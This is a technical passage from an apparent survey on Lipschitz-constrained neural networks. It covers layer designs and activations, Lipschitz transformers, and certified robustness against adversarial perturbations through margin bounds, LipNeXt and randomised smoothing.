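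Convolutions need extra work because their Lipschitz constant depends on the full matrix, not just the kernel. A Fourier transform turns a convolution that wraps around the image's edges into a separate small matrix for each frequency. The convolution is 1-Lipschitz exactly when all of these matrices have norm at most 1, so one can enforce the bound by applying the Cayley transform to each. The resulting kernel is as large as the image, so the network has to multiply in the frequency domain, which takes two Fourier transforms per layer even after training. AOL instead works directly on the small kernel.

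### Why ReLU is a poor fit

Orthogonal matrices preserve the gradient's length, but ReLU deletes the gradient's component for every inactive neuron. The gradient therefore keeps its full length only where every neuron that affects the output is active, and there the network is linear. Anil and colleagues prove that a network is linear if its matrices have norm 1, its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, and its activations act on single neurons, never decrease and are 1-Lipschitz. The theorem also covers tanh and sigmoid.

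ReLU networks whose layers have spectral norm at most 1 can't represent even the absolute value, which has slope 1 or $-1$ everywhere except at zero. The usual formula $|x|=\rho(x)+\rho(-x)$ uses two matrices of spectral norm $\sqrt2$, and dividing each by $\sqrt2$ to meet the limit gives $|x|/2$. In experiments, Anil and colleagues found that norm-constrained ReLU networks kept most of their neurons active most of the time, which preserved the gradient norm but made the networks less nonlinear.

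### Sorting activations

Anil and colleagues propose GroupSort, which divides a layer's neurons into groups and sorts the values in each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin. Near almost any input, sorting only reorders the coordinates, so it preserves the gradient's $p$-norm for every $p$.

MaxMin represents the absolute value exactly:

1. Multiply $x$ by the column $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, which has norm 1. This gives $(x,-x)/\sqrt2$.
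2. Sort the pair, larger value first, which gives $(|x|,-|x|)/\sqrt2$.
3. Multiply by the row $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, which also has norm 1. The result is $|x|$.

They also prove that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output as closely as desired on a closed and bounded region. The proof uses a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which requires only that the networks can match any pair of values the Lipschitz bound permits at any two points, and that the maximum and minimum of two networks are networks of the same type. Running the two networks side by side and sorting their outputs gives the maximum.

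The theorem uses the Euclidean norm for inputs but limits all matrices after the first in the ∞-norm. This matters for the side-by-side step because two 1-Lipschitz networks that share an input have a joint Lipschitz constant of 1 if the ∞-norm is used for their outputs, but up to $\sqrt2$ if the Euclidean norm is used. The theorem therefore doesn't cover networks whose matrices are all orthogonal, which are the ones people usually train.

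### Residual layers that make ReLU work

ReLU can also represent the absolute value if the layer has a suitable skip connection. Convex potential layers (CPL) compute

$$x-\frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}\,W\rho(W^\top x+b).$$

With one input, $W=1$ and $b=0$, this is $x-2\rho(x)=-|x|$.

The Jacobian of the layer is $I-\frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}WDW^\top$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of ReLU slopes, each 0 or 1. The eigenvalues of $WDW^\top$ lie between 0 and $\|W\|_2^2$, so those of the Jacobian lie between $-1$ and 1. Since the Jacobian is symmetric, its norm is at most 1. Bounding the skip connection and the ReLU branch separately would give a bound of 3.

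The experiments below include two related designs. SLL replaces the single number $\|W\|_2^2$ with a separate scale for each neuron, computed much as in AOL. Sandwich layers parameterise the ReLU networks that satisfy the LipSDP condition, the semidefinite bound described earlier.

*Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) proves that residual networks of this kind with ReLU activations can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded region. A variant with extra linear maps between the layers needs only $d+3$ coordinates per layer for $d$ inputs. Brau and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody has proved such a result for several outputs, the case that matters for classifiers.

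### Learned spline activations

In *Improving Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks by Learning Activation Functions*, Ducotterd, Goujon and colleagues (2022) let each neuron learn its own piecewise-linear activation. No activation can be steeper than 1, whereas the penalty of Aziznejad and colleagues only discourages steep activations. Because the constraint limits steepness, the penalty on second-order total variation only has to keep the number of kinks small. Ducotterd and colleagues prove that a best solution exists and that its activations need at most $M-2$ kinks for $M$ training examples.

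One method stores an activation as its values on a grid with spacing $T$. Before each use, it computes the differences between neighbouring values, clips them to the range from $-T$ to $T$, adds them up again and restores the original average. For example, with $T=1$ the values $(0,3,2)$ have differences 3 and $-1$. Clipping changes the 3 to 1, which gives the new values $(\tfrac43,\tfrac73,\tfrac43)$. An earlier method divided the whole activation by its steepest slope after each training step, which would have flattened the second piece from a slope of $-1$ to $-1/3$. In function-fitting tests by its developers, the newer method did much better, helped by a learned scale $\alpha$ that changes $\sigma(x)$ to $\sigma(\alpha x)/\alpha$ without changing its steepest slope.

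Neumayer and colleagues proved that activations with three linear pieces are as expressive as any others that act on single neurons in 1-Lipschitz networks, which suggests that simple splines are enough. However, reducing an activation to three pieces may require extra layers, so more pieces can still help in a network of fixed depth.

Ducotterd and colleagues compared activations by estimating Wasserstein distances. The Wasserstein distance between two sets of data is the largest difference in average output that any 1-Lipschitz function can produce between them, so a more expressive network should give a larger estimate. They also trained GANs and measured the quality of the generated digits with the inception score, where higher is better.

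| Activation | Distance between Gaussian mixtures, 20 inputs | Distance between real and generated digits, 7 layers | Inception score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 11.64 | 0.960 | 1.88 |
| Absolute value | 13.19 | 1.406 | 2.19 |
| GroupSort | 13.25 | 1.436 | 2.17 |
| Learned spline | 13.24 | 1.439 | 2.38 |

ReLU is clearly worse in all three columns, while the other activations estimate similar distances. This is consistent with another of their results, that 1-Lipschitz networks with absolute values, GroupSort or parametric ReLU can represent the same set of functions on a bounded region. The choice among these three depends mostly on how easily they train.

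At every noise level, splines performed best at removing noise from images. With a moderate penalty, the average activation had only 1.07 to 1.44 linear pieces, so most neurons had become linear.

### Does penalising the product make it tight?

Kuang and colleagues argue that the product bound is loose mainly because ordinary training does not optimize for tightness. A large network can compute nearly the same function with many different sets of weights. Some sets have a much smaller product of norms, for example because their matrices are better scaled or stretch directions more evenly. Penalizing the product moves the network towards these weights with little loss of accuracy. In their model of linear networks, described earlier, the penalty removes all the looseness.

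It can't do so for ReLU. By the theorem of Anil and colleagues, no ReLU network computes $|x|$ with a spectral product of 1, however long one penalises it. Kuang and colleagues therefore change the activation as well. Theirs turns each coordinate $x$ into two:

$$x\;\mapsto\;\big(\lambda\cos(x/\lambda),\;\lambda\sin(x/\lambda)\big),$$

with a learned scale $\lambda>0$. The derivative is $(-\sin(x/\lambda),\cos(x/\lambda))$, which always has length 1, so no neuron is ever inactive.

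The activation also makes biases unnecessary, because

$$w\sin(x+b)=(w\sin b)\cos x+(w\cos b)\sin x .$$

In the earlier example, the sine waves cancelled because half of them were shifted by $\pi$. The function was constant, but the spectral product was large. In the new form, the weights themselves add up to zero, so the product is also zero.

They tested the method on MNIST with networks of width 100, for ten target bounds from 10 to 100. The table gives the training loss, in millionths, for five of the targets. The last two columns show results for the penalty on the product.

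| Target bound | Sandwich | AOL | CPL | SLL | ReLU, penalty | Cosine–sine, penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 440 | 16,600 | **305** | 395 | 3,300 | 548 |
| 16.7 | 41.7 | 4,600 | **31.6** | 48.0 | 322 | 36.6 |
| 21.5 | 9.85 | 2,100 | 12.5 | 26.4 | 83.9 | **8.97** |
| 46.4 | 0.802 | 82.8 | 3.60 | 6.74 | 0.928 | **0.207** |
| 100 | 0.0209 | 5.51 | 0.293 | 2.35 | 0.0152 | **0.0084** |

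The cosine–sine network had the lowest loss at the seven loosest targets, and CPL had the lowest at the three tightest. With ReLU, the penalty never had the lowest loss, and at a target of 10 its loss was 11 times that of CPL. Most of the success at tight bounds therefore depends on the new activation.

Still, the penalised ReLU network beat all four certified designs at the three loosest targets, probably because it was easier to train. The measurement may also have favoured it, since the average for the penalised networks includes only steps at which they met the target. The result can't be due to the product being a better bound, because LipSDP is never looser than the spectral product. Any ReLU network that meets the target by its product therefore also meets it by LipSDP, and Sandwich layers can represent all such networks.

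The differences matter little for classifying digits. Every method at every target reached a test accuracy between 98.05% and 98.79%.

In a second experiment, they trained autoencoders, which compress an image to $d$ numbers and reconstruct it. Each autoencoder had to be 1-Lipschitz in a norm learned along with its weights. The natural comparison is principal component analysis (PCA), the best linear method. The table shows the reconstruction error on the training images, in thousandths.

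| Method | $d=8$ | $d=32$ | $d=128$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCA | 37.87 | 17.24 | 4.29 |
| Sandwich | 42.01 | 19.10 | 7.77 |
| MaxMin | 37.87 | 17.24 | 4.27 |
| ReLU, penalty | 37.87 | 19.09 | 6.02 |
| Cosine–sine, penalty | 33.37 | 13.28 | 3.38 |

The cosine–sine network reduced PCA's error by 12% to 24%, depending on $d$, and also had the lowest error on test images. No other method beat PCA by more than about half a percent. MaxMin also preserves gradients, so preserving them is evidently not enough for this task. The cosine–sine network's advantage may come partly from its size, because doubling the coordinates gives it about 50% more weights than the MaxMin autoencoder.

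These results are encouraging for such a simple bound, but they all come from small networks on MNIST. They are also indirect evidence of how tight the bound is, since easier training could also explain a low loss at a given bound.

### Transformers with enforced bounds

Newhouse and colleagues applied hard limits to a much larger model, the 145-million-parameter transformer mentioned earlier. They changed its architecture in four ways:

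- Each residual connection computes the weighted average $\frac{N-1}{N}x+\frac1N\,\text{block}(x)$, where $N$ is the number of such connections. If the block has constant 1, so does the average.
- Attention divides its dot products by the vectors' length $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$, and multiplies its output by 1/3. It then has constant 1 as long as its inputs have size at most 1.
- The activation is GELU divided by 1.1289, its steepest slope.
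- There is no layer normalisation.

They measure matrices by a rescaled spectral norm, which compares the root-mean-square sizes of inputs and outputs.

The choice of optimiser turned out to be important. Muon, a recent optimiser, makes the singular values of each update roughly equal, so the norm of an update is at most the learning rate $\eta$. Ordinary weight decay of strength $\lambda$ then sets a hard limit of $1/\lambda$. If a matrix has norm at most $1/\lambda$, decay and the update leave it with norm at most

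$$\tfrac1\lambda(1-\lambda\eta)+\eta=\tfrac1\lambda .$$

AdamW offers no such guarantee, because the spectral norm of its updates has no fixed limit.

Newhouse and colleagues also designed two ways to limit the weights. Spectral soft cap, for use with Muon, applies the polynomials $s-\alpha s^3$ and then $s+\alpha s^3$ to every singular value $s$, using only matrix multiplications. With $\alpha=0.1$, a singular value of 1 shrinks by 2.7%, while one of 0.1 shrinks by only 0.0003%. Newhouse and colleagues prove that a suitable $\alpha$ always offsets the growth from a Muon update. Spectral hammer, for use with AdamW, finds the largest singular value after each step and sets it to the limit. This doesn't guarantee that the weights stay within the limit, because a single update can push several singular values above it.

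They compared these methods with older ones by training 1,600 small image classifiers and 800 small transformers, the latter on Shakespeare's plays. Muon reached lower losses at lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW. With AdamW, only spectral hammer was competitive. In one pair of classifiers, both about 45% accurate, the bound was 15.2 with Muon and soft cap, and 7,618.8 with AdamW and weight decay.

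A transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2, trained on Shakespeare, correctly predicted 60% of the test characters. Its loss was lower than a published baseline's, although that baseline may not have been well tuned. The larger model, trained on internet text, was much harder to constrain.

| Model | Limit on each matrix | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
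| Ordinary transformer | none | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |

Matching the ordinary transformer also took four times as much training data. The modified architecture failed to train without limits on its weights, so the limits helped with stability.

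The weighted average in the residual connections explains why the bound grows so fast. If every block has Lipschitz constant $c$, the bound for the whole network is $(1+\frac{c-1}N)^N$, which approaches $e^{c-1}$ as $N$ grows. This value is 1 when $c=1$ and about 8,100 when $c=10$. With a norm limit of 16 per matrix, a block with two matrices can have $c=256$. Attention blocks can have even larger constants, since theirs also grow with the size of their inputs.

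In 2026, Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, designed an attention layer that works like a CPL. It updates a token $x$ by

$$x-\eta\sum_j p_j\,Ay_j,\qquad p_j\propto e^{x^\top Ay_j},$$

where the $y_j$ are the tokens in the context. The sum is the gradient of a convex function of $x$, whose second derivatives lie between 0 and the largest $\|Ay_j\|_2^2$. The layer is therefore 1-Lipschitz in $x$ if $\eta$ is at most 2 divided by that maximum.

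They prove that transformers built from these layers can approximate any single-output function that is 1-Lipschitz in $x$ and Lipschitz in the context, with any number of tokens. The constant of 1 holds only when the context stays fixed. For changes to the context, the constant is finite but depends on the depth and the range of the inputs. In a language model, changing the text also changes the context, so this theorem doesn't give the whole model a constant of 1.

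As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with robustness guarantees comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz control of transformers more useful for stable training.

### Choosing a method and spotting failure

A parameterisation is the safest choice if the limit has to hold at every step or if nobody will check the final network. For fully connected layers, orthogonal matrices with MaxMin are a good default. CPL and SLL suit residual networks and allow ReLU. AOL is simple and quick to compute for convolutions, but it had the highest loss of the six methods at every target in the MNIST comparison. *Orthogonium* (2026) provides tested PyTorch versions of many of these layers.

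A penalty on the product is easier to add to an existing network, and it is enough if only the final bound matters. For a transformer, limiting the weights with Muon can stabilise training, but it is unlikely to give a small Lipschitz bound at full accuracy.

| Sign of failure | How to check | What to try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Underfitting: the training loss stays far above that of an unconstrained network | Raise the target bound and retrain | If the loss falls, the target was too tight; if not, change the activation or layer type |
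| Vanishing gradients: the steepest slope found is far below the limit | Look for singular values well below 1 and for ReLUs that are always active | Orthogonal matrices, sorting activations or residual layers |
| Drift: matrices that should be orthogonal no longer are | Recompute all singular values in high precision | More orthogonalisation steps, then a final rescaling |

Of these problems, only drift can invalidate the bound, and it is easy to miss because the network may still perform well. If each of 50 matrices has norm 1.01 instead of 1, the bound rises from 1 to 1.64. Low-precision arithmetic makes such errors more likely, and power iteration can miss them, so the final check should use Gram iteration or another method that gives an upper bound on each norm. If the product of these upper bounds exceeds the target, dividing the network's output by the ratio of the product to the target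 restores the guarantee.

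## Turning the bound into a robustness certificate

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier's prediction wrong. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that changes too small to see could make deep image classifiers mislabel images. Many proposed defences worked against known attacks but later failed against stronger ones. A certificate avoids this problem by proving that no perturbation below a stated size, the certified radius, can change the prediction.

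The usual measure of success is certified accuracy at a radius $\varepsilon$, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least $\varepsilon$. Both conditions are necessary because, as Brau and colleagues stress, a certificate proves only that a prediction is stable. A network that misclassifies an image with high confidence can have a large certified radius there.

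### From margin to certified radius

Let $F(x)$ be the vector of class scores, $y$ the predicted class, and $M(x)$ the margin, which is the score of $y$ minus the highest other score. Let $L$ be any upper bound on the Euclidean Lipschitz constant of $F$, such as the product bound. If the input changes by $\delta$, the scores change by a vector $\Delta$ of length at most $L\|\delta\|_2$. The gap between $y$ and any other class $j$ is then

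$$F_y(x+\delta)-F_j(x+\delta)\;\ge\;M(x)+\Delta_y-\Delta_j$$
$$\ge\;M(x)-\sqrt2\,\|\Delta\|_2\;\ge\;M(x)-\sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

The gap stays positive, and the prediction stays the same, as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ is below

$$r(x)=\frac{M(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

The $\sqrt2$ comes from the worst direction in which the scores can move. If the score vector moves a distance of 1, the gap shrinks most when the winning score falls by $1/\sqrt2$ and the rival score rises by $1/\sqrt2$, which reduces it by $\sqrt2$. The factor is 1 if inputs and outputs are both measured in the 1-norm, and 2 if both are in the ∞-norm.

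With a margin of 1, the certified radius is 0.707 if the bound is 1 and 0.028 if the bound is 25. The smaller radius is well below 36/255, or about 0.141, a common test radius for images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. A perturbation of size 36/255 could change one colour value by 36 of the 255 brightness steps, or 1,296 values by one step each.

The factor $\sqrt2$ can make the certified radius smaller than necessary. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) gives a second formula that treats the last weight matrix separately. If $w_i$ is the row that computes score $i$, and $L'$ bounds the Lipschitz constant of the rest of the network, the gap between scores $y$ and $j$ has Lipschitz constant at most $L'\|w_y-w_j\|_2$. Suppose the last matrix has rows $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$. Its spectral norm is about 14.1, so the first formula divides the margin by $\sqrt2 \cdot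 14.1L' \approx 20L'$. The rows differ by $(0,2)$, so the second formula divides the margin by only $2L'$ and certifies a radius ten times as large.

### Why a small constant is not enough

Dividing all of a network's scores by 100 divides both its Lipschitz constant and every margin by 100, so the certified radii don't change. In the extreme case, a constant function has Lipschitz constant 0 and no margin. A large margin also doesn't guarantee robustness if the function is steep. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary 56-layer network has a margin of 10.2, yet a change of about 0.07 in the right direction reduces that margin to zero. For the same image, a 1-Lipschitz network certifies a radius of about 0.24.

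Training therefore has to enlarge the margin relative to the bound. Lipschitz-margin training adds $\sqrt2\,cL$ to every score except that of the correct class before computing the loss, where $c$ is the desired radius. The loss is then small only if the correct class's original score exceeds every other by more than $\sqrt2\,cL$, the condition for a certified radius above $c$. Training can meet this condition by raising the margin or lowering $L$.

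A larger $c$ usually lowers ordinary accuracy. If two images of different classes are a distance $D$ apart, no classifier can be both correct and robust at a radius above $D/2$ on both. Even where the classes are far enough apart, a function with limited steepness has to use its slope where that reduces the loss most. Tsuzuku and colleagues tested their method on a 16-layer residual network trained to read house numbers. Compared with ordinary weight decay, the method lowered accuracy on unperturbed images from 98.3% to 96.4% but raised accuracy under a strong attack of size 0.5 from 21% to 55%. The median certified radius was only 0.029. Raising it above 0.08, with a slightly modified network, lowered ordinary accuracy to 86%.

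Later losses are designed to use the network's slope more carefully. EMMA, for example, requires the largest margin only against the currently closest rival class. Another loss reduces the reward for images whose margins already exceed the target, leaving more of the network's capacity for the others.

### From measuring the bound to training for it

Szegedy and colleagues multiplied the layers' norms to explain why adversarial examples were possible, and found very large bounds. A large product makes the resulting certificates tiny, though it doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist. According to Tsuzuku and colleagues, early certificates of this kind were far smaller than one brightness step, even for small networks.

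Tsuzuku and colleagues showed that training can tighten the product bound. On a small network for 28-by-28-pixel images, the ratio of the bound to the steepest slope they found fell from about 39.9 with ordinary training to 1.42 with Lipschitz-margin training. The median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02. For comparison, an attack fooled the ordinarily trained network with perturbations of median size 0.97.

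GloRo networks, from Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, build the certificate into the classifier as an extra class that means "not certified". If $y$ is the winning class and $K_i$ bounds the Lipschitz constant of score $i$, the score of the extra class is

$$\max_{i\neq y}\big(F_i(x)+(K_i+K_y)\,\varepsilon\big).$$

Suppose the two class scores are 3 and 1, and both constants equal 1. At $\varepsilon=0.5$ the extra class scores 2, which is below 3, so the prediction has a certificate. At $\varepsilon=1.5$ the extra class scores 4, which is above 3, so the network abstains. Since the extra class is never the right answer, an ordinary classification loss penalises every training example that lacks a certificate. Leino and colleagues reached 63% certified accuracy on MNIST at a radius of 1.58, and could train a large model within hours on Tiny-ImageNet,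 a set of small images in 200 classes.

### LipNeXt and billion-parameter certificates

For several years these methods worked mainly on small images, and larger networks brought little improvement. *LipNeXt* scales them to between 1 and 2 billion parameters with a network whose matrices are all orthogonal. Its blocks compute

$$X\;\mapsto\;\sigma\big(MR^\top S(R(X+p))+b\big),$$

where $X$ holds a vector of channels for every position in the image.

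1. The learned array $p$ tells the network where each position is. Adding it doesn't affect distances.
2. The orthogonal matrix $R$ mixes the channels at each position.
3. The shift $S$ moves one sixteenth of the channels one step up, and the same number down, left and right. Values that leave the image on one side return on the other. Then $R^\top$ undoes the mixing.
4. The orthogonal matrix $M$ and the bias $b$ form an ordinary layer.
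5. The activation $\sigma$ takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest alone.

The shifts replace convolutions, which are hard to keep orthogonal. *LipNeXt* justifies this choice with a theorem: a single-channel convolution that wraps around the edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or $-1$, which makes it a shift. For short kernels in one dimension, this follows because a distance-preserving kernel must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. If the kernel had more than one nonzero weight, one could shift it until only the first and last of them overlapped, and their product would have to be zero, which is impossible. The published theorem omits the condition that the kernel be short. Without it, the theorem fails on a ring of four pixels, where the kernel $(1,1,1,-1)/2$ also preserves all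 distances. The omission doesn't affect LipNeXt's certificates, because shifts preserve distances in any case.

To keep a matrix orthogonal during training, the optimiser multiplies it by $e^A$, where $A$ is a small skew-symmetric matrix derived from the gradient. Because $A$ is skew-symmetric, $e^A$ is orthogonal, and so is the product. Computing $e^A$ exactly at every step would take too long, so the optimiser uses $I+A+\tfrac12A^2$ for small $A$ and adds one or two more terms if $A$ is larger. The approximation errors build up slowly, so after each pass through the data the optimiser replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Removing this correction lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 from 73.2% to 72.3%, while removing the spatial shifts lowered it to 53.6%.

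The next table gives accuracy on unperturbed images and certified accuracy at three radii, both in percent. BRONet, from 2025, was the best earlier network in every column except the last. None of these networks used extra training data.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Unperturbed | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | AOL | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
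| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 64 million | 53.3 | 41.3 | 30.5 | 21.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 75 million | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
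| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 64 million | 42.5 | 32.0 | 21.8 | 15.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

LipNeXt has higher certified accuracy than BRONet at every radius when the two are about the same size, so its advantage doesn't come only from extra parameters. AOL has the highest certified accuracy at the largest radius on CIFAR-10, but it loses ten points or more of ordinary accuracy to achieve this.

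On CIFAR, even larger versions of LipNeXt had better ordinary accuracy but worse certified accuracy, because they overfitted. Adding images from a diffusion model (an AI image generator) to the training data fixed this. With those images, a 512-million-parameter LipNeXt reached 92.7% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 81.7% certified accuracy at radius 36/255, compared with 87.2% and 78.3% for BRONet. On CIFAR-100, its certified accuracy at the same radius was 55.2%, compared with 49.1% for BRONet.

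For ImageNet, *LipNeXt* reports separate models for two radii:

| Network | Parameters | Unperturbed, trained for radius 1 | Certified at 1 | Unperturbed, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 18.8 | 14.2 | 45.6 | 35.0 |
| BRONet | 86 million | not reported | not reported | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet, extra data | 86 million | not reported | not reported | 52.3 | 40.7 |
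| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 40.2 | 21.1 | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.0 | 22.4 | 57.0 | 41.2 |

The 8-point gain at radius 1 is substantial, but the comparison network is about one fortieth of the size. At radius 36/255, the 2-billion-parameter model is only half a point ahead of BRONet with extra data. These appear to be the best published results for Lipschitz networks as of December 2026.

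Certified accuracy rises steadily but slowly with network size. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, quadrupling the network's width, which takes about 16 times as many parameters, raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. The 1-billion-parameter LipNeXt trained faster than the much smaller BRONet, whose Fourier transforms need slower, higher-precision arithmetic. On the same hardware, one pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for LipNeXt and 10.5 minutes for BRONet.

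### Why smoothness may require many parameters

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke gave a theoretical reason to expect robust networks to be large in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). About $n$ parameters are usually enough to fit $n$ training examples. Bubeck and Sellke proved that a smooth fit needs many more. If the inputs have $d$ coordinates and typical length 1, a model with $p$ parameters that fits the data has a Lipschitz constant of at least order

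$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. A constant that doesn't grow with $n$ or $d$ therefore takes about $nd$ parameters.

The theorem has three main assumptions. First, the labels are noisy, and the model fits the training labels more closely than it could without memorising some of the noise. Second, the inputs come from a distribution on which any Lipschitz function is nearly constant, such as a high-dimensional sphere, or from a mixture of not too many such distributions. Third, the parameters aren't astronomically large, and a small change in them changes the function only a little.

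The proof is a counting argument. Because a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ is nearly constant on such inputs, it matches the noise in $n$ labels with probability at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to match the noise only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. Solving for $L$ gives the theorem.

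For ImageNet, $nd$ is about 180 billion, roughly 90 times the number of parameters in the largest LipNeXt. This number isn't a reliable target, because natural images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixel values, and the theorem leaves out constant factors. The theorem also applies only to networks that fit their training labels, and Lipschitz networks often underfit. LipNeXt's improvement with size is consistent with the theorem but doesn't test it.

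### Randomised smoothing

The main alternative for Euclidean perturbations is randomised smoothing. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names randomised smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two approaches with the best results. Smoothing works with any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input and predicts the class that the classifier outputs most often.

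Brau and colleagues point out that this is also a Lipschitz method. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities of the two most likely classes under the noise, and let $\Phi^{-1}$ be the inverse of the normal distribution function. Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to a class's probability gives a function of the input with Lipschitz constant at most $1/\sigma$, whatever the original classifier was. The gap between two classes then has constant at most $2/\sigma$, and dividing the gap by this constant gives the certified radius

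$$\frac\sigma2\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.64.

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a large network, so we have to estimate them by sampling, and the guarantee holds only with high probability. According to *LipNeXt*, the rate of false certificates is usually below 0.1%, and certifying each image takes thousands to tens of thousands of network evaluations. Large radii need many samples. If the network assigns 100 noisy copies to the same class, we can be 99.9% confident that the probability of that class is at least 0.933, which certifies a radius of $1.5\sigma$. If it does so for 10,000 copies, the lower bound rises to 0.9993 and the radius to $3.2\sigma$. Because certification takes so much computation, most evaluations use at most 1,000 test images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for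 Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up certification nearly tenfold by replacing much of the sampling with an approximate formula.

A Lipschitz certificate is deterministic and takes one evaluation. But randomized smoothing is more accurate on large images, because it can use any classifier, including a transformer. One variant uses a diffusion model to remove the added noise before passing the image to an ordinary classifier, an approach that *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also adopts. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported in 2022 that this method certified 71% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, while the largest LipNeXt certifies 41.2% at a smaller radius of 0.141.

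### Certificates for every pixel

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) extends Lipschitz certificates to semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel. Each pixel has its own margin and so its own certified radius $r_i$. Certifying each pixel separately would be too pessimistic, because an attacker has to change many pixels' classes with a single perturbation.

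The Lipschitz bound limits the total change in all the scores. Since different pixels have different scores, the squared changes add up, and a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can change a set of pixels only if

$$\sum_i r_i^2\le\varepsilon^2 .$$

To find the largest possible set, one sorts the pixels by radius and adds them to the set, smallest first, until the next pixel would exceed the limit. Suppose four correctly labelled pixels have radii 0.06, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.20. At $\varepsilon=0.11$, an attacker could change any one of the first three, but no attack can change more than two at once, so at least half of the pixels stay correct.

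On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, Massena and colleagues compared their network with a smoothing method called SegCertify:

| Radius | Method | Evaluations per image | Certified pixel accuracy (%) | Time per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | Lipschitz network | 1 | 81.8 | 0.1 seconds |
| 0.10 | SegCertify | 60 | 53.5 | 59.8 seconds |
| 0.10 | SegCertify | 80 | 83.1 | 62.1 seconds |
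| 0.17 | Lipschitz network | 1 | 77.3 | 0.1 seconds |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 38.9 | 60.3 seconds |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 84.8 | 63.3 seconds |

Smoothing is more accurate if it has enough samples, but it takes about 600 times as long. To compare the certificates without differences in network quality affecting the result, the researchers also ran both methods on the same Lipschitz network, using photographs of pets. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 samples to give the better certificate in that test.

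The method is fast enough for live video, but its guarantees can be weak. In a test on finding polyps in images from inside the body, the certificate guaranteed only that the network would miss no more than 61% of polyp pixels at a radius of 0.1, and no more than 87% at 0.3.

### Is a global bound too crude?

Some researchers doubted that a single bound for the whole input space could give useful certificates, because a local bound can be much tighter. That tightness is a good reason to use local bounds for networks not trained for certification. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, used them to obtain the largest certified radii then known for two large image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-16.

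The objection is weaker if training can change the network. Leino and colleagues prove that if local bounds certify a classifier at radius $\varepsilon$ on a finite set of points, some other classifier makes the same predictions on those points and certifies them with a global bound. For two classes, the proof goes as follows:

1. Points with different predictions are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, since otherwise their certified balls would overlap.
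2. Assign every other input the class of its nearest point in the set. Any input on the boundary between the classes is equally far from the nearest point of each.
3. If a point $x$ were within $\varepsilon$ of such a boundary input, so would be a point of the other class, and the two would be at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. This contradicts the first step.
4. Let the new score be the distance to the boundary, positive for one class and negative for the other. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, and its size exceeds $\varepsilon$ at every point in the set.

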